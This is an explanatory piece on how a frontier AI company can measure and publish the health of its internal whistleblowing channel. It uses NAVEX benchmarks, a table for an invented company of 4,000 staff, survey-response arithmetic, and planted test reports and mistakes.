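A company can learn more from its own records, but the number of reports it counts depends on which channels it logs. NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's anonymous line, found that the median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, or 66 a year for a company with 4,000 staff. The median was 2.36 (94 reports) among organisations that log every channel, including emails and conversations with managers, and 1.06 (42 reports) among those that count only web forms and hotline calls. A company that switched from the narrower count to the broader one could therefore appear to double its reports without anyone speaking up more.

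NAVEX's median is also a little high as a benchmark because NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports a year. A firm of 200 people, for example, is included only if it has at least five reports per 100 staff.

A bigger difficulty is that nearly half of all reports concern workplace conduct, such as harassment or rudeness, and only 0.69% concern product quality and safety. At that rate, the company of 4,000 would receive about one such report every two years. A frontier AI company should count concerns about its models separately, including any that staff settle in ordinary discussions and somebody writes down.

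The table compares the benchmark with the results of an invented company.

| Measure | Latest published figure | Typical company of 4,000 | Invented company of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 1.65 per 100 staff | 66 | 30 |
| Anonymous reports | 55% | 36 | 24 (80%) |
| Time to close a case | 28 days | 28 days | 40 days |
| Substantiated reports | 44% | 29 | 10 (33%) |
| Retaliation claims | 1.2% of reports | 0.8 | 0 |
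| Staff who feel safe raising concerns | No median; the Future of Life Institute's target is 70% | 2,800 people at the target | 58% |
| Planted reports handled properly | None | None | 7 of 12 |

The invented company's directors might see little wrong if they looked at each of the first five rows alone. Thirty reports, 40 days and 33% are all within the middle half of NAVEX's organisations. Only the share of anonymous reports is above the middle half, which runs from 30% to 72%. Together with the poor survey result, that high share suggests that the low count comes from fear. If only six of the 30 reports had been anonymous and 90% of staff had felt safe, a better guess would be that people settle most problems openly.

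The number of reports also varies by chance. A company that expects 66 reports in a given year will often get eight more or fewer, so its board shouldn't read much into one small change. The board should never give managers a target for the number of reports, because they could meet it by discouraging staff from reporting or by asking them to file trivial complaints.

NAVEX reports that the median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. For safety concerns, a company should measure how often the reporter gets a reasoned answer before the company makes the decision at issue. In the weakened-model example, a company that matched the NAVEX median would have closed the case after the release.

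NAVEX treats a high share of substantiated reports as a good sign, since it suggests that staff know what to report and that investigators do their job. But a share near 100% would worry a safety team, because it would mean that people spoke only when they already had proof. The company should publish separate rates for reports of facts and reports of forecasts. It should also expect a lower rate for anonymous reports. Investigators at the median organisation substantiated 34% of them, compared with 50% of named reports, perhaps because it is harder to ask an anonymous reporter for details.

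A year without retaliation claims is almost no evidence that the safeguards work, because a typical company of this size, with 0.8 claims expected in a year, would have none about 45% of the time. Companies in NAVEX's data confirmed only 16% of retaliation claims, and at that rate a company of this size would confirm one in about eight years. Claims can also fail for good reason. A London tribunal judge dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager, according to the Future of Life Institute. AIWI suggests also tracking how many people who report concerns leave the company afterwards. A company could compare their departure rate with that of their colleagues, but it would need several years of data and could include only reporters who gave their names.

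**Staff trust.** Anonymous survey results should be read with non-respondents in mind. If 2,400 of the 4,000 staff respond and 80% of them feel safe, the company seems to pass the 70% mark easily. But if only half of the other 1,600 feel safe, the true figure is 68%. An outside firm should run the survey, and the company should publish the response rate with the result.

**Planted test reports.** A director or outside evaluator can send the channel realistic but fictional concerns and check whether anyone acknowledges them, asks sensible questions, tells the right people and protects the reporter's identity. Twelve a year would be enough to learn something. A channel that handles 70% of reports properly has only about a 1% chance of getting all twelve right, but a 24% chance of a perfect score if only four are sent. The invented company's result of seven out of twelve should alarm its board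 more than any other in the table.

Test reports shouldn't contain accusations against real people, and the director should stop each test before experts spend days on it. A tired investigator might also dismiss a real warning as another test, so investigators have to treat every report as real until the director says otherwise.

Planted reports test whether the company answers, but not whether staff speak up. To test that, the company could plant a harmless mistake, such as a wrong version number in a test log, and count how many people mention it. Security teams already run similar tests by sending staff fake phishing emails. If 40 people opened the log and four mentioned the mistake, the company could estimate that a witness has about a 10% chance of speaking up, though the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 24%. Staff may resent such tests if they discover them by accident, so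 the company should announce that it runs them. It should also never record who stayed silent, and should correct the mistake before anyone relies on it.

All of this is straightforward to publish except the details of the concerns, which the public most wants to know. If three people out of 4,000 raised concerns about dangerous models, describing each concern could reveal who raised it. The company could instead publish the total and the number answered in time, and let an embedded evaluator read the files. The evaluator could say publicly whether the answers were serious, without describing the concerns.
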